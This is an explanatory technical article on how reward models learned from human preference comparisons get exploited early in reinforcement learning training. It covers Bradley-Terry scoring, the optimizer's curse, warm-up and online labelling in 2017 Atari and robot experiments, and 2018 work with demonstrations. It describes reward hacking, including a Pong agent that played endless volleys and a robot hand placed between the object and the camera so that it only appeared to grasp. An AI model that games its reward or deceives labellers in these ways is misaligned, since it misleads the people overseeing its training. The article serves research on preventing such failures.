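# Reward hacking early in training: how reward models learned from human preferences are kept from being exploited

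## How a reward is learned from comparisons and why it misleads most at the start

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but many tasks have no score. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a well-scrambled egg, though most people can pick the better of two attempts. Researchers therefore use these choices to train a neural network, called the reward model, to score attempts, and the agent learns to maximise those scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and AI companies use it to shape how chatbots answer.

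A reward model only estimates what people want, and an agent that maximises this estimate tends to settle on behaviour for which the estimate is wrong. Reward hacking means getting a high learned reward through behaviour that people would not want. It can happen at any stage of training, but the risk is different at the start because the reward model has been trained on few comparisons, most of them of clumsy behaviour, while the agent may already be learning from its scores.

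### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) sets out the loop that most later work follows. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is random at first. The agent plays a game or moves a simulated robot, and the system cuts the recording into clips of one or two seconds. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says they cannot be compared, in which case the pair is discarded. The system then fits the reward model's scores to all the comparisons collected so far, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn higher scores. The changed policy produces new clips, and the cycle repeats. Policy training, human comparison and reward model fitting run at the same time, so the agent does not wait for the person.

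Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than absolute scores because the comparisons were far more consistent. People took three to five seconds over an average comparison, and their feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The reward model scored the rest. This saves human effort, but it is also the method's weak point, because the agent learns almost entirely from scores that no person has checked.

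For language models the loop has the same parts. The policy is the model that writes the answers, and people compare two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard version, which starts from a better position than a random game-player. The policy first learns to imitate answers written by people. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The developers also finish training the reward model before the policy starts to learn from it.

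### From choices to scores

The reward model gives a score to each step of a clip, and the scores add up to a total. A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the totals to the choices. If clip A has total R(A) and clip B has total R(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Chess ratings work the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. If the first clip's rewards total 2 and the second's total 1, the formula gives e² / (e² + e¹), or 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), which is 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that about 73 people in 100 would choose the first clip.

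Training means changing the network's weights until such predictions fit the recorded choices. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = − Σ [ μ(A) log P(A over B) + μ(B) log P(B over A) ]

The sum runs over all labelled pairs. If the person chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0; for a tie, both are one half. In the example, the loss increases by −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks the first clip, and by −log 0.27, or 1.31, if they pick the second. The larger penalty pushes the network to narrow or reverse the gap.

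Adding 10 to both totals, making them 12 and 11, leaves the probability at 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Comparisons therefore cannot fix the zero point of the reward, however many are collected. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by shifting the learned rewards to an average of zero and rescaling them to a constant spread. The missing zero point does no harm when every run lasts equally long. If the agent can end a run early, however, adding a positive constant to the reward at every step favours prolonging the run, while adding a negative one favours ending it quickly.

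The size of the gaps does matter. Totals of 4 and 2 give a probability of 0.88, so the spread of the scores ought to reflect how reliably people agree, but with only a handful of labels it may not. If those labels are perfectly consistent, the network can always reduce its loss by widening the gaps. The loss for each correct prediction is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and less than 0.01 at a gap of 5. Long training on little data can therefore produce extreme scores. Christiano and colleagues restrained this by penalising large weights and by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the probability for a gap of 1 from 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps every prediction below 0.95.

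### Why the first scores are unreliable

The reward model is a neural network that starts from random weights, so its scores are arbitrary before training. It will still score one way of moving the joystick slightly above another. Reinforcement learning works on such differences, so an agent that starts learning straight away will be trained toward whichever movements happen to score higher. Rescaling the scores to a constant spread makes this worse because it enlarges tiny accidental differences to the size of real ones.

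Many reward functions fit the first labels. A comparison without ties carries at most one bit of information, so ten comparisons can sort all possible reward functions into at most 1,024 groups, and the functions within each group rank all ten pairs the same way. Suppose that in each early pair, people preferred the robot that was both more upright and further forward. A reward for posture and a reward for progress then fit equally well, but an agent that maximises posture alone may learn to stand still. More data narrows the choice, but *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data.

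The same looseness appears in practice, even with many more than ten labels. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models for language tasks that had nearly the same accuracy on data like their training data, but their scores diverged on unfamiliar data. When used to pick the best of sixteen answers, two models built from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time. These models were trained on complete preference datasets, so a reward model trained on only its first batch of labels should be even less constrained.

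The early labels also have poor coverage, meaning that they represent little of the behaviour the agent might reach, because the clips come from a policy that acts almost at random. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) points out that such a policy visits few kinds of situation and does nothing coherent, so people struggle to judge its clips at all. Labels on a robot twitching on the floor give little guidance on how to score a robot that runs. The agent will eventually need scores for running, and the network will have to extrapolate to produce them.

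McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, show how extrapolation can go wrong in a toy world of two rooms joined by a doorway. The true reward, which the learned one should match, comes from staying in the inner room. The agent that gathered the clips mostly stayed there, so the labels hardly covered the outer room. In the outer room, the reward network sometimes gave high scores that matched no true reward, which the paper calls "reward delusions". When the researchers froze the learned reward and worked out new policies for it, some did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. These labels came from a competent agent, so gaps in coverage can also occur after the start of training, but a random policy leaves gaps where good behaviour lies.

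Updating the reward model is the obvious fix, but the old reward can keep influencing the agent's training. Many agents have a value function, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. If each step earns a reward of 1 and the agent discounts future reward by 1% per step, the value function will settle near 100. If the next batch of labels shows that the behaviour deserves 0, the correct value immediately becomes 0, but the value function stays near 100 until it has been trained on enough new experience. Until then, it steers the policy using the old reward. Agents that reuse stored experience also have outdated rewards in storage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the usual algorithms assume a reward that doesn't change.

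Early updates probably shift the reward model's scores most, because fifty new labels double a dataset of fifty but add only 1% to a dataset of 5,000. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) measured this drift in two simulated walking tasks by tracking how much the predicted reward for the same recorded step varied from one update to the next. Reward models that also learned how the environment responds to actions gave steadier scores than ordinary ones, mainly when there were few labels. The paper attributes part of the improvement in its policies to that steadiness, though those reward models may also have been more accurate.

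### Choosing the best behaviour selects the largest error

If these errors made scores too low as often as too high, they would be harmless to an agent that chose its behaviour at random. They can still mislead this agent because it chooses the behaviour with the highest score, and so tends to favour behaviours whose scores are too high.

Suppose ten behaviours are all truly worth 0, and the reward model scores each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. No single score is biased, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, all of it error. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces this figure from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, who named the effect the optimizer's curse. With three behaviours the average is 0.85, and with a hundred it is about 2.51. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives 5.015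 as the average distance between the highest and lowest of a hundred such draws, and by symmetry the highest lies half that distance above zero on average. For a million behaviours the figure is still a little under 5. The overestimate grows slowly but keeps growing as behaviours are added, and a policy search runs through a very large number of them.

The effect does not depend on the normal distribution. Ben-Haim gives a short proof for any unbiased scores. The truly best behaviour is worth at least as much as the top-scoring one, and the top-scoring one scores at least as high as the best. So score minus true worth is at least as large for the top-scoring behaviour as for the best one. The scores don't affect which behaviour is truly best, and that behaviour's score is unbiased, so its difference averages zero. The top-scoring behaviour's difference must therefore average zero or more.

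In the extreme case where all behaviours are equally good, their scores differ only because of the reward model's errors. When behaviours differ in true worth, a high score partly reflects that worth, and the share that does depends on the reward model's accuracy. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for this share based on the score's reliability, which is the fraction of its variance that comes from true worth. The table shows the results for ten behaviours whose true worth has a standard deviation of 1, using reward models of increasing accuracy.

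| Standard deviation of the error | Reliability | Average score of the pick | Average true worth of the pick | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 4.87 | 0.49 | 4.38 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |

A perfect reward model would select a behaviour worth 1.54 on average. The crudest of the three models selects one worth about a third of that, but scores it far higher than the other two score their selections. Someone who looked only at the learned reward would conclude that the crudest model had trained the best agent.

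Real reward models differ from this calculation in two ways, one that weakens the effect and one that strengthens it. First, a single network scores every behaviour, so its errors are not independent, and Smith and Winkler showed that positively correlated errors shrink the effect. If the network overrates everything by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. Second, errors differ in size and are largest where training data is sparsest. Suppose again that ten behaviours are all worth 0, but nine are familiar, with errors of standard deviation 0.5, and one is unfamiliar, with errors of standard deviation 3. The unfamiliar one scores highest about 40% of the time, compared with 10% if all errors were the same size, and when it does, its score is too high by nearly 3 on average. Maximising the learned reward therefore draws the agent towards behaviour that no one has labelled.

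A model that is accurate on average can still badly overrate the option it ranks highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a predictive model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on randomised past data. The model's highest-rated option lies where the data are sparse, and it yields none of the predicted gain. The example is deliberately simple, a straight line fitted to one variable, but the same failure can occur whenever an optimiser is free to choose options that the data barely cover.

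### Why an early mistake can last

More labels should correct the score of an overrated behaviour, provided people can compare it with something better. When the agent moves to that behaviour, it appears in the agent's clips, people choose the better alternative, and the score falls. If the agent does the same thing every time, both clips look alike, and the reward model cannot learn from the comparison that an alternative would have been better.

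Randomly chosen pairs of clips rarely contrast two behaviors when the agent seldom uses one of them. Suppose the agent has two ways to behave and uses the better one with probability p. Two random clips show one of each with probability 2p(1 − p), which is half of all pairs at p = 0.5, about 2% at p = 0.01, and about one pair in 5,000 at p = 0.0001. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons for a whole Atari game, so at p = 0.0001 a run like theirs would yield, on average, about one comparison between the two behaviors. Choosing pairs cleverly helps only a little, because the system can choose only from clips that the agent has produced.

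Overrated behaviour is easier to correct than underrated behaviour, because the agent keeps doing it and so produces clips for people to judge. The agent avoids behaviour that the reward model underrates, so there are no clips of it and its score can stay low indefinitely. Even a corrected reward may come too late. The agent learns from what it tries, so if it has almost stopped trying an action, it gets almost no signal to resume it, however highly the reward model now scores it. In their robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues adjusted a bonus for varied actions because a changing reward can leave the agent exploring too little. They also gave the reward model some training before the Atari agents began to learn, to avoid "irreversibly learning a bad policy". An agent that keeps some randomness in its choices can still recover from a bad start, but this takes more time and labels.

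### Reward hacking, overoptimisation and unstable training

Overoptimisation is training past the point where more learned reward brings less true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in language models. Early in training, a high score goes with real quality, but later, strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. The early scores are more reliable because the reward model is fully trained before the policy starts to change, and the policy starts out close to the answers that people labelled. The claim that rewards mislead most at the start applies to the 2017 loop, where both networks start untrained and the agent can exploit the reward from its first updates.

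Researchers usually measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they take the ratio of the policy's probability for an output to a reference model's probability for the same output, then average the logarithm of that ratio over the policy's own outputs. The divergence is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference model seldom produces. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and the policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

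A training run can also fail because it is unstable, without any reward hacking. The value function lags behind a changing reward, the updates overshoot, and the policy changes erratically without improving. The learned reward then usually stalls or swings along with the true one. In reward hacking, the learned reward climbs steadily while the true reward stagnates or falls, so the training curves appear healthy. Wang and colleagues similarly observe that reward hacking in large models rarely looks like a total collapse. Christiano and colleagues found an example of instability without hacking in their robot agents, which were less stable under a learned reward than under the true one but performed about as well on average.

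Unstable training and reward hacking can make each other worse, since a policy that changes abruptly may reach a region where the learned reward is far too high and stay there. But they need different remedies, because smaller policy updates can stabilize training but won't stop an agent from steadily optimizing a wrong reward. Researchers need both the true reward and the learned one to tell the two problems apart. This is a large part of why so much of the evidence comes from games and simulated robots, where a program can track the true score and hide it from the agent.

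## Atari games and simulated robots, 2017: training the reward model before the agent

Christiano and colleagues tested their training loop on eight simulated robot tasks, such as walking, hopping and balancing a pole, and on seven Atari games. All of these tasks already have a score. To make the agent learn only from comparisons, the researchers hid the scores from it and used them only to measure how well it had learned. They blacked out the part of the screen where each game shows its score. They also removed the signals for losing a life or for a robot falling over, because the moment when a run ends reveals a lot about the task.

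### Three processes at once

The three parts of the loop (playing, comparing clips and refitting the reward model) run as separate programs, and none waits for the others. On the researchers' hardware, the reward model typically processed one label for every ten steps an Atari agent played.

Matthew Rahtz later rebuilt the system as a side project, and his code repository, *learning from human preferences*, documents how the programs avoid delaying each other. If the person is still busy with earlier clips, the playing program discards new ones and keeps playing, since clips are very easy to produce. The system keeps all of the person's answers because they are scarce.

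The start of training is the one point at which Christiano and colleagues made the agent wait.

### The first labels and the warm-up

For each Atari game, the researchers collected 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy, about 9% of the 5,500 labels used in a full run. They then trained the reward model for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, before the agent began to learn. This was meant to keep the agent from learning a bad policy early on that it could not unlearn.

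According to the paper's appendix, the warm-up consists of 200 passes through 500 labels, or 100,000 label readings. At one reading per ten steps of play, the same amount of training alongside the agent would take a million steps. The Atari agent updated its policy every 80 steps (sixteen copies of the game, five steps in each), so it would have made about 12,500 updates in that time. A million steps is only 2% of a run of 50 million, which leaves the agent plenty of time to make better updates, so if the warm-up matters, it is because the early ones are hard to undo.

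For the robots, the researchers collected 175 of the 700 comparisons (25%) at the start. The paper describes the 200-epoch warm-up only for Atari, but *rl-teacher*, the version of the code that OpenAI released, includes a warm-up for robots too. In its worked example, a simulated arm moves at random to produce clips, and training then pauses until a person has labelled 175 pairs. The arm starts to learn only after the reward model has trained on those labels and stopped improving.

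The researchers told the contractors labelling the clips to choose the one "in which better things happen". When the robot is flailing, both clips usually show bad behaviour, one slightly less bad than the other, so even after the warm-up the reward model has little basis for scoring good behaviour.

### Labels that thin out but never stop

After the first batch, people go on comparing clips of the agent's current behaviour, at a falling rate. This is online labelling. For Atari, the rate after T frames of training is roughly proportional to

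5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

The table shows this calculation for three points in a run. The last column is calculated as if the remaining 5,000 labels followed the curve smoothly over 50 million frames. The actual scheduled rate fell in steps every 5 million frames, and people labelled less evenly than any formula would predict.

| Frames of training (T) | Rate relative to the start | Labels per million frames |
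|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 417 |
| 5 million | 0.5 | 208 |
| 50 million | 0.09 | 38 |

On this curve, about 1,450 labels arrive in the first 5 million frames and about 200 in the last 5 million. The robots' schedule has the same shape with 2,000,000 in place of 5,000,000, so the rate halves sooner. Christiano and colleagues describe the schedule as a compromise between giving the agent a decent reward model from the beginning and letting that model adapt as the agent reaches situations it could not reach before.

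There is little evidence that the exact shape of the label schedule matters. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared falling, constant and rising label rates in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for this kind of training, keeping the total number of labels the same. The falling schedule doubled the size of the first batches and the rising one halved it, but neither did much better than the constant rate in most tasks. They used a later algorithm, PEBBLE, and error-free synthetic labels, so the result may not carry over to Atari agents with human labellers. But Rahtz also asked for labels at a constant rate, and his agents learned to play Pong from synthetic labels. From human labels, they learned to keep level with other cars in the racing game Enduro.

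Large departures from the schedule may matter more. Progress on the hopping robot was irregular in the run with human labels, which the paper attributes to one contractor who strayed from the usual labelling schedule. This was an accident in a single run, but it is the paper's only example of what happens when labels come at the wrong time.

The Atari reward model trains continuously on a buffer of the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels still have influence when the total grows large. On the smooth curve, the last of the 500 warm-up labels leaves the buffer after about 16 million frames, a third of the way through the run. By the end, the buffer contains nothing from before about frame 8 million. Once the warm-up labels are gone, they can protect the agent only through what the network retains from training on them.

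Forgetting makes sense if the reward model only has to guide the agent that is training now, but it could be a problem if the reward model will be reused. In experiments with a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues found that when labels were concentrated on good behaviour, the original agent performed well but new agents trained from scratch on the frozen reward model did worse. Their explanation is that such a reward model has been trained on too few examples of the progression from bad behaviour to good.

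### A steadier score from few labels

The 2017 system calculates the reward by averaging three networks' scores. Each network trains on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. Each sample misses about 37% of the comparisons, and the system uses those to check how well the network predicts labels it has not trained on.

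Before averaging, the system rescales each network's scores to the same mean and spread. Suppose one network scores two behaviours 10 and 0, while the other two score them 0 and 1. The plain averages are 3.3 and 0.7, so the first behaviour ranks higher only because one network's scores are on a larger scale. After rescaling, the first network's scores are +1 and −1 and the others' are −1 and +1. The averages are then −1/3 and +1/3, so the second behaviour ranks higher. Averaging reduces errors that the networks make separately but not errors they share, and networks trained on much the same clips of random behaviour probably share many.

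The assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time limits how much a single wrong label can affect the reward model. Without it, one mistake among 500 early labels could substantially change the whole network. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 times the Bradley–Terry probability plus 0.05. If the reward model scores one clip 5 points higher than another and the person chooses the lower-scoring clip by mistake, the loss is 5.0 under the plain formula and 2.9 under the adjusted one. The adjusted loss can never exceed 3.0, however large the difference in scores.

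During training, the researchers adjusted the penalty on large weights to keep the loss on unseen comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons. A higher ratio means that the network is memorising its labels, which is a real danger when it trains on the same 500 labels 200 times.

### An agent that can follow a changing reward

Any reinforcement learning algorithm could in principle maximise the learned reward, but Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods because the reward keeps changing. These methods adjust the policy directly, using experience that the agent has just gathered. The current reward model has scored that experience, so the agent does not learn from outdated rewards. However, the agent needs far more experience, because it uses each piece briefly and then discards it.

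The researchers used an algorithm called A2C for Atari and one called TRPO for the robots. TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy, and it normally relies on that limit to keep the agent exploring, which may not be enough when the reward changes. The researchers therefore adjusted only one setting of the learning algorithms, the entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions. They set its weight to 0.01 on every robot task except swimming, where they used 0.001.

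The Atari agents had an entropy bonus with the same weight of 0.01. An agent that splits its choices evenly between two actions earns 0.0069 per step from it, and one that picks the same action 99% of the time earns 0.0006. The learned Atari reward has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the bonus can't outweigh a clear difference in reward. It mainly stops the agent from abandoning an action over a tiny difference in predicted reward, which early in training is likely to be an error in the reward model.

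### Results

On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was more helpful during training because it rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant. There, human labels were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

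The Atari results were mixed. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the agent matched or nearly matched one trained on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong. It learned Seaquest and Qbert more slowly but ended up near the same level, and in SpaceInvaders and Breakout it improved substantially but never caught up. The 5,500 human labels often worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. With human labels, the Qbert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, however, the agent trained on human labels outperformed the one trained on the true reward. Random exploration seldom gets a car past its rivals, so an agent trained on the true reward struggles to start learning, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

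Three of the researchers wrote more bluntly in a blog post, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), than in the paper, saying that the system failed to work at all on a couple of games, "like Qbert and Breakout". Each result with human labels also comes from a single run, which can prove little. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Rahtz describes repeating a successful run three times on a toy task, moving a dot to the middle of a square. The same settings succeeded only once.

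The method was most useful where no score existed. The hopping robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the result was less elegant.

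### What happens when labelling stops early

Christiano and colleagues ran six ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They

- chose clip pairs at random;
- used one network in place of three, again with random pairs;
- gathered labels only at the beginning;
- dropped the penalty on large weights;
- compared single moments rather than clips (robots only);
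- fitted the reward model to true total scores rather than to comparisons.

Agents performed poorly when labels were gathered only at the beginning of training. This caused the paper's best-known failure, in which the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It played extremely long volleys, repeating the same sequence of shots.

The paper's explanation is that the agent moves on to situations that the early labels did not cover, so the reward model captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, a paddle moving at random loses nearly every point, so its clips often show the ball getting past it but hardly ever past the opponent. A reward model fitted to those clips can learn that losing a point is bad without learning that winning one is good. Under such a model, no play earns more reward than an endless volley, which scores zero in the actual game, better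 than losing but well short of winning.

Leike and colleagues, who call the volleys reward hacking, explain them differently. The reward model has to estimate rewards for situations where it has no feedback, some of its estimates are too high, and the agent seeks out the situations with the highest estimates. The two explanations are compatible, and an observation by Rahtz suggests how they might combine. In his Pong runs, the learned reward seemed to rise slightly each time the agent hit the ball. That helps a beginner, who has to learn to hit the ball before anything else. But if the reward model also gives nothing for winning a point, the agent earns more by prolonging the rally than by scoring.

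More early labels did not prevent the failure. The appendix gives 5,000 pretraining labels for the Atari ablations, which appears to describe this condition and would be ten times the usual first batch. Synthetic labels also contain no mistakes. So the reward model had plenty of accurate labels, but it lacked labels of the behaviour that the agent went on to learn. This is the main argument for online labelling. Once volleys appear in the clips, a person can compare one with a won point, and the reward model can learn the difference.

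This works only while the agent still occasionally wins a point, so new labels need to arrive as quickly as the agent's behavior changes. That is harder with contractors who work in shifts than with a program that supplies labels immediately.

Online labelling also depends on the labeller being able to see what the agent is doing. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Labellers were watching the robot's current behaviour and rewarded it anyway. More labels of the same kind would have made the problem worse. OpenAI solved it by adding thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

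### Choosing comparisons by disagreement

The system uses disagreement among its three networks as a measure of uncertainty when choosing which pairs of clips to show people. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each network predict which clip the person will prefer, and sends the person the pairs whose predictions vary most. If the networks put the chance that the person prefers the first clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is 0.107. If they all put it at 0.5, the variance is zero, so the system treats the pair as a known tie and skips it. The system uses disagreement only to select pairs, while later work also uses it to lower the reward.

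Choosing the pairs on which the three predictions differ most should get more out of each label, but on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation. They would have preferred to measure how much an answer is likely to improve the agent, and the spread of three predictions is a poor substitute for that. Rahtz's early experiments also went better with random pairs, so he left the method out. He wondered whether it uses too many labels on strange clips and too few on ordinary ones.

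Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence for something close to that guess. They trained an agent to cross a flat square to a goal and plotted which clips each method selected. Selecting by disagreement and selecting at random both often yielded clips from places that the current policy no longer visited. Labels on those clips may improve the reward model overall, but they do little for the agent. Choosing only from recent behaviour worked much better. On simulated walking tasks, performance dropped when they took 20% or 50% of the comparisons from the agent's whole history.

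These agents kept a long record of past behaviour to choose clips from, so the explanation would apply less well to the 2017 system if that system drew its clips mostly from recent play. Choosing pairs by disagreement also works in some cases. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues found that it beat random choice on a four-legged walking task, even though the simulated teacher judged more of the selected pairs to be ties. Across these results, a label is most useful when it concerns something the agent is currently doing.

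### The missing test of the warm-up

None of the six ablations removes the warm-up. The condition with labels only at the beginning comes closest, but it keeps the early training and removes the later labels. The paper doesn't show whether an Atari agent that skipped the 200 epochs would have got stuck, started more slowly, or done just as well. A simple experiment would give two sets of agents the same first 500 labels and the same schedule afterwards, but let one set start learning while the reward model is still untrained. It would need many runs, because agents might get permanently stuck only occasionally, and an average of three runs could easily miss that.

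Rahtz's reproduction left out the ensemble, the falling label rate, the penalty on large weights and the assumed 10% error, and his agents still learned. This suggests that none of the four is essential in those games. But he kept the 500 initial comparisons and, by default, the 200 epochs, so his reproduction doesn't show whether that initial training is needed. He suggests a warm-up of only ten epochs for anyone who reuses a saved set of labels.

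Indirect evidence suggests that a reward model's starting point matters. In *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, Verma and Kambhampati (2023) looked at the scores that untrained reward models give to the squares of a small grid. The areas with high and low scores changed with the random seed. When the high area was near the goal, the agent ended up doing significantly better than when it was elsewhere, even though both agents later received labels. The researchers then trained the network to give every visited square the same score of 0.4 before the first label. Results varied less and improved on average. The grids were at most 15 squares by 15, and the averages on the smaller one cover three runs. Even so, the results show that chance differences in the first scores can still affect the agent after later labels, which the warm-up is supposed to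 prevent.

Their remedy differs from the 2017 warm-up because it removes the arbitrary preferences without replacing them with any knowledge. Other researchers have tried to supply some knowledge without asking people for more labels. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that labels every step in recordings of poor behaviour zero and trains the reward model on them before any human feedback arrives. In *RIME* (2024), the agent first explores for a bonus that the program computes itself, and the reward model learns to predict that bonus. When the agent then switched to the learned reward, its performance dropped less and recovered faster than without this preparation. Of the results here, this comes closest to a test of warming up a reward model. But the agent in *RIME* had already learned to explore and could lose that skill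 at the switch, whereas the Atari agents of 2017 started untrained.

The warm-up is now a default in imitation, an open-source library for this kind of training. According to the documentation page *Preference Comparisons*, the library sets aside 10% of the comparisons for a randomly initialised agent, then trains the reward model for 200 times as many epochs as in a normal round before the agent learns anything. The page gives the same reason for this as the 2017 paper, in nearly the same words. The library also lowers the label rate over the course of training, as the paper did, but picks clips at random by default.

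## Atari games with demonstrations, 2018: a better starting agent and a test with frozen rewards

The Atari agents of 2017 began with random play, so little of value happened in the clips people saw during the first 500 comparisons. For *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had an expert game tester record a few sessions of each game, and they trained the agent to imitate these demonstrations before anyone compared its clips.

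Demonstrations can take the agent to parts of a game that random play hardly ever reaches, which gives people something worth comparing. They also take less human time than comparisons. At the paper's rate of 750 labels an hour, 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours, while the recordings lasted between 12 minutes (Breakout) and 84 minutes (Q\*bert).

### Imitation before reward

The agent uses deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD). A network estimates how much reward will follow each possible action, and the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. The network's training loss has two main terms. The first fits the estimates to the rewards. The second applies only to the demonstrations and pushes the estimate for the tester's action above those for all other actions by a margin of 1. The second term needs no reward, so the agent can learn from it while the reward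 model is still untrained.

The start-up sequence takes advantage of this:

1. The agent trains on 20,000 batches of demonstrations. The untrained reward model gives only small random values, which add some noise but hardly compete with the imitation term.
2. The imitating agent plays, and the annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from its play.
3. In some runs, a program adds 1,000 automatic labels. It pairs each of the 1,000 clips from step 2 with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as the better one.
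4. The reward model trains on 50,000 batches of labelled pairs.
5. The agent trains on another 60,000 batches of demonstrations, this time with rewards from the trained reward model.
6. The agent plays 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. The reward model stays fixed during a round, then trains on 6,250 batches drawn from all the labels so far.

With 16 pairs in a batch, step 4 amounts to 800,000 readings, or an average of 1,600 for each of the 500 labels. That average is eight times as high as in the 2017 warm-up. To keep the network from memorising so few labels, the researchers added noise to its input, randomly switched off parts of it during training and penalised large predicted rewards.

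The agent cannot exploit the reward model in step 5, because it learns only from recordings and does not yet act. By the time it can explore to increase the learned reward, the reward model has trained on at least 500 comparisons of fairly competent play. But the paper never tests the agent without the reward warm-up or without the second round of imitation, so its results don't show how much either contributes.

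### Old experience with current rewards

Unlike the 2017 agents, DQfD stores its last million steps and learns from them repeatedly. A million steps is ten rounds of play, so the reward model may have changed ten times since the agent recorded the oldest steps.

Ibarz and colleagues therefore stored what the agent saw and did but not the reward. Each time the agent draws a batch from storage, the current reward model scores it, so the agent learns from the latest reward even when it studies old recordings. With stored rewards, outdated ones would stay in use for up to a million steps. (A 2021 system for simulated robots reaches the same end by rewriting all its stored rewards after each update.)

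Some effects of the old reward remain. The network's estimates of future reward need time to adjust to the new one. The system also draws stored steps more often if the network's estimates for them had large errors when it last used them, and those errors may have been calculated with an earlier reward model.

Keeping the reward fixed within each round gives the agent a steady target for 25,000 updates, at one update every four steps. Stability was hard to achieve in this system. The policy and the reward model both have to learn to interpret the same screen, so the researchers tried sharing weights between them, and also tried copying weights from the policy to the reward model, but both methods destabilised training. Sharing probably did so because every update to the policy also changed the features that the reward model uses to calculate its scores.

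A method for learning from unlabelled frames also caused instability and brought little improvement. The researchers tried two algorithms that predict the whole distribution of future reward rather than its average, to make the agent less sensitive to the reward's scale, but could not get them to train stably. Imitation was so fragile that blacking out the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations than on the agent's own screen reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that depend most on demonstrations.

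### Results on nine games

The researchers kept six games from the 2017 work and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which agents rarely find points by chance. Most runs used synthetic labels based on the game score. The table compares the average scores of the tester and of agents trained on a learned reward using demonstrations, 6,800 synthetic labels and the automatic labels. The last column shows scores for the same algorithm trained on the true reward.

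| Game | Tester | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

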